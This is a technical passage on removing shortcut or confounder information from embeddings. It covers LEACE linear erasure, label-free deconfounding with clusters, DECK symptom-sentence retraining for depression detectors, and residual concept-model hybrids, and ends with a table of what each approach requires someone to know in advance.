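Search and clustering often compare embeddings directly, so there is no readout to retrain. Linear erasure changes the embedding itself so that no linear readout can recover a chosen attribute, here called the *confounder*. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied an erasure method called LEACE to text embeddings, with a document's source or language as the confounder.

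The method looks for the smallest change that leaves every dimension uncorrelated with the confounder. If X is the embedding and C the confounder, the solution multiplies the centred embedding by

P = I − W⁺AA⁺W, with W = Σ_XX^(−1/2) and A = WΣ_XC

where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the embedding, Σ_XC its covariance with the confounder, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. W rescales the embedding so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. AA⁺ picks out the directions that vary with the confounder, which the formula subtracts, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two sources, this removes one direction and gives both sources the same average embedding. With k sources, it removes at most k − 1 directions.

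Fan and colleagues tested ten embedding models. For Swiss court summaries in German and Italian, erasure increased how often a search ranked a document's counterpart in the other language first, from 17.5% to 82.6% with the largest E5 model. When they clustered newspaper articles, bills and executive orders by topic, every model's clusters matched the 21 topics better after erasure. Erasers fitted to one collection did not reduce average performance on unrelated search tasks. But removing source information didn't help with English news from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a handful of articles.

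These tests concern similarity between documents and not the prediction of a label under shift, where erasure has an extra danger. Suppose an embedding of reviews has only two dimensions, each +1 or −1. The first, t, records whether the review is positive, and the second, c, whether it has a star. If the star is right in 90% of reviews, the correlation between t and c is 0.8, and erasing the star turns (t, c) into

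(t − 0.8c, 0)

In the 90% of reviews where the star and the label agree, the first dimension shrinks from ±1 to ±0.2. A readout could still use it, but a little noise would hide most of the signal. If the star were always right, t − c would be zero for every review, and erasure would delete the label along with the shortcut. Fan and colleagues also warn that the projection can alter the content of interest when that content depends on the confounder. Fitting the eraser on balanced data avoids this loss because the correlation is then zero and t is unchanged.

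Erasure needs a source or language label for every document it is fitted on. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, replaced these labels with automatically generated clusters. On Swiss legal texts in three languages, the clusters apparently matched the languages, and the results were the same as with true labels. A new linear classifier could then predict the language of unseen documents with an AUROC of only 0.577. On summaries of US court cases from three sources, the clusters worked less well, with an AUROC of 0.699 against 0.615 for true labels.

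An algorithm that erases the most obvious clusters does so whether or not they represent something unwanted. If a collection divides most clearly by topic, the algorithm may erase the topic. Kiepura and colleagues also found that nonlinear classifiers could sometimes recover the confounder when linear ones were close to chance. A random forest trained on an embedding after erasure might therefore still use the shortcut.

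### Teaching an opaque model what the questions ask

Question features bring in outside knowledge about what matters, and an opaque model can learn some of it. Novikova and Shkaruta (2022), in *DECK*, wrote 23 tests for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT models fine-tuned to detect depression. Seventeen of the tests add a sentence about a symptom from the PHQ-9 questionnaire, such as "I feel tired all the time", and check that the model's confidence doesn't move in the wrong direction. For each model, Novikova and Shkaruta then added the sentences from the tests it did worst on to the training texts and fine-tuned it again.

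The score on out-of-distribution (OOD) data rose in all 14 comparisons, by a median of 8.9 points. The largest F1 increase, given as 53.93% in the abstract, is a rise of 53.93 points, from 11.80 to 65.73.

The largest rise was for a RoBERTa model trained on single utterances from clinical interviews and tested on tweets. It performed poorly even on interviews like those in its training data, with an F1 of 13 and an AUROC of 51%. About 53% of the test tweets come from users labelled depressed, so a model that labels every tweet as depressed would have an F1 of 68.96, above the retrained model's 65.73. The original model probably labelled too few tweets as depressed, and the retrained one probably labels far more.

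The same check casts doubt on most of the other gains. None of the retrained models beats the "always depressed" rule on this set of tweets or on the interviews, and two RoBERTa models match its score exactly. On the third data set, which is small and has balanced classes, the rule scores about 67 and the retrained models score between 70 and 80. Two of those four improvements are statistically significant. The published AUROC values don't show whether retraining made the models better at ranking texts, because they cover only the models before retraining and the code computes them from yes/no predictions.

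DECK is therefore only weak evidence that symptom knowledge makes BERT more robust. LSL, the embedding that learned from KnoBo's concept labels, is a stronger example of the same idea because it closed most of the gap with KnoBo on reversed X-rays.

### Adding an embedding to the questions

PCBM-h, which adds an opaque second predictor to a concept model, comes from *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes how to train this predictor, the *residual*. The concept model comes first, and the residual then learns to correct its output:

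prediction = W·c(x) + R·φ(x) + b

Here c(x) contains the concept scores, φ(x) is the embedding, and R holds the weights of the residual. If each concept score is a linear function of the embedding, so that c(x) = C·φ(x), the prediction becomes (WC + R)·φ(x) + b. Without restrictions on R, WC + R can take any value, so the hybrid can reproduce any linear probe, including one that relies on a shortcut.

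In the review example, training in this order brings the shortcut back. The question-based model gives the answer a weight of 1.10. The residual that best improves its predictions on the training data adds weights of 1.39 for the tone and 2.20 for the star. Together, the model and the residual equal the original embedding readout, so the hybrid fails as that readout does when the star reverses. PCBM-h failed in the same way on KnoBo's reversed tests.

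*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a version that instead joins the concept scores and the embedding into one vector and fits a single readout to it. This protects the concepts even less, because the readout can give them no weight from the start.

In the original paper's tests on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, PCBM-h mostly agreed with the concept model when the concept model was confident, and changed its prediction mainly when the concept model was unsure and likely to be wrong. This pattern doesn't rule out a residual that uses a shortcut, which would behave the same way on familiar data, where the shortcut helps with uncertain cases. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that the residual improved predictions slightly and had no significant effect on how much accuracy rose as people corrected the concepts.

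The restrictions researchers have tried on the opaque part don't reliably keep shortcuts out. In the depression study, even a single free number per post was enough to let one in. MixCEM's use of uncertainty doesn't help when the model is confident but wrong. CONDA penalizes overlap with the existing concepts, but a shortcut that no question covers doesn't overlap with them, so it isn't penalized.

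Fitting the residual on balanced data addresses the cause more directly. In the review example, the star's weight in the residual would then be zero, and the tone's weight would stay at 1.39. The hybrid would score 80% regardless of how the star relates to the label, the same as the repaired embedding. This approach would need the same shortcut labels as DFR.

### What someone has to know in advance

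| Approach | What someone must know | Data needed besides the task's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | the shortcut | balanced examples with the shortcut recorded |
| Reweighting by the network's errors | that exceptions exist | held-out examples that include exceptions |
| Linear erasure | the confounder | its value for each document |
| Erasure with clusters | that the main clusters are unwanted | none |
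| Teaching concepts to the network | the stable signals | concept labels or example sentences |
| Question set | the stable signals | answers, or a model that can give them |

Reweighting usually requires more shortcut labels than the table suggests. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods for this problem use data with shortcut labels to choose their settings, even when they don't train on those labels.

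Knowing one shortcut may not be enough either. With two labels and five yes/no shortcuts, a fully balanced data set has to cover 2⁶ = 64 combinations, many of which may be rare or missing. The writer of a question set can leave out a shortcut, such as a hospital's scanner settings, without having thought of it. But the writer has to think of every stable signal that matters, whereas a repaired embedding keeps signals that nobody listed. Whatever answers the questions must also avoid using the shortcut, and a writer who doesn't know about the shortcut can't test for this.

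KnoBo's comparison with LSL tests a question set against a repaired embedding, but the repair is extra concept training. The experiments on last-layer retraining and erasure compare treated embeddings with untreated ones or with other remedies, not with question sets, so they can't show whether KnoBo would still beat a probe refitted on balanced X-rays. A fair test would also refit KnoBo's readout on those X-rays, because the shortcut affected KnoBo's predictions too.
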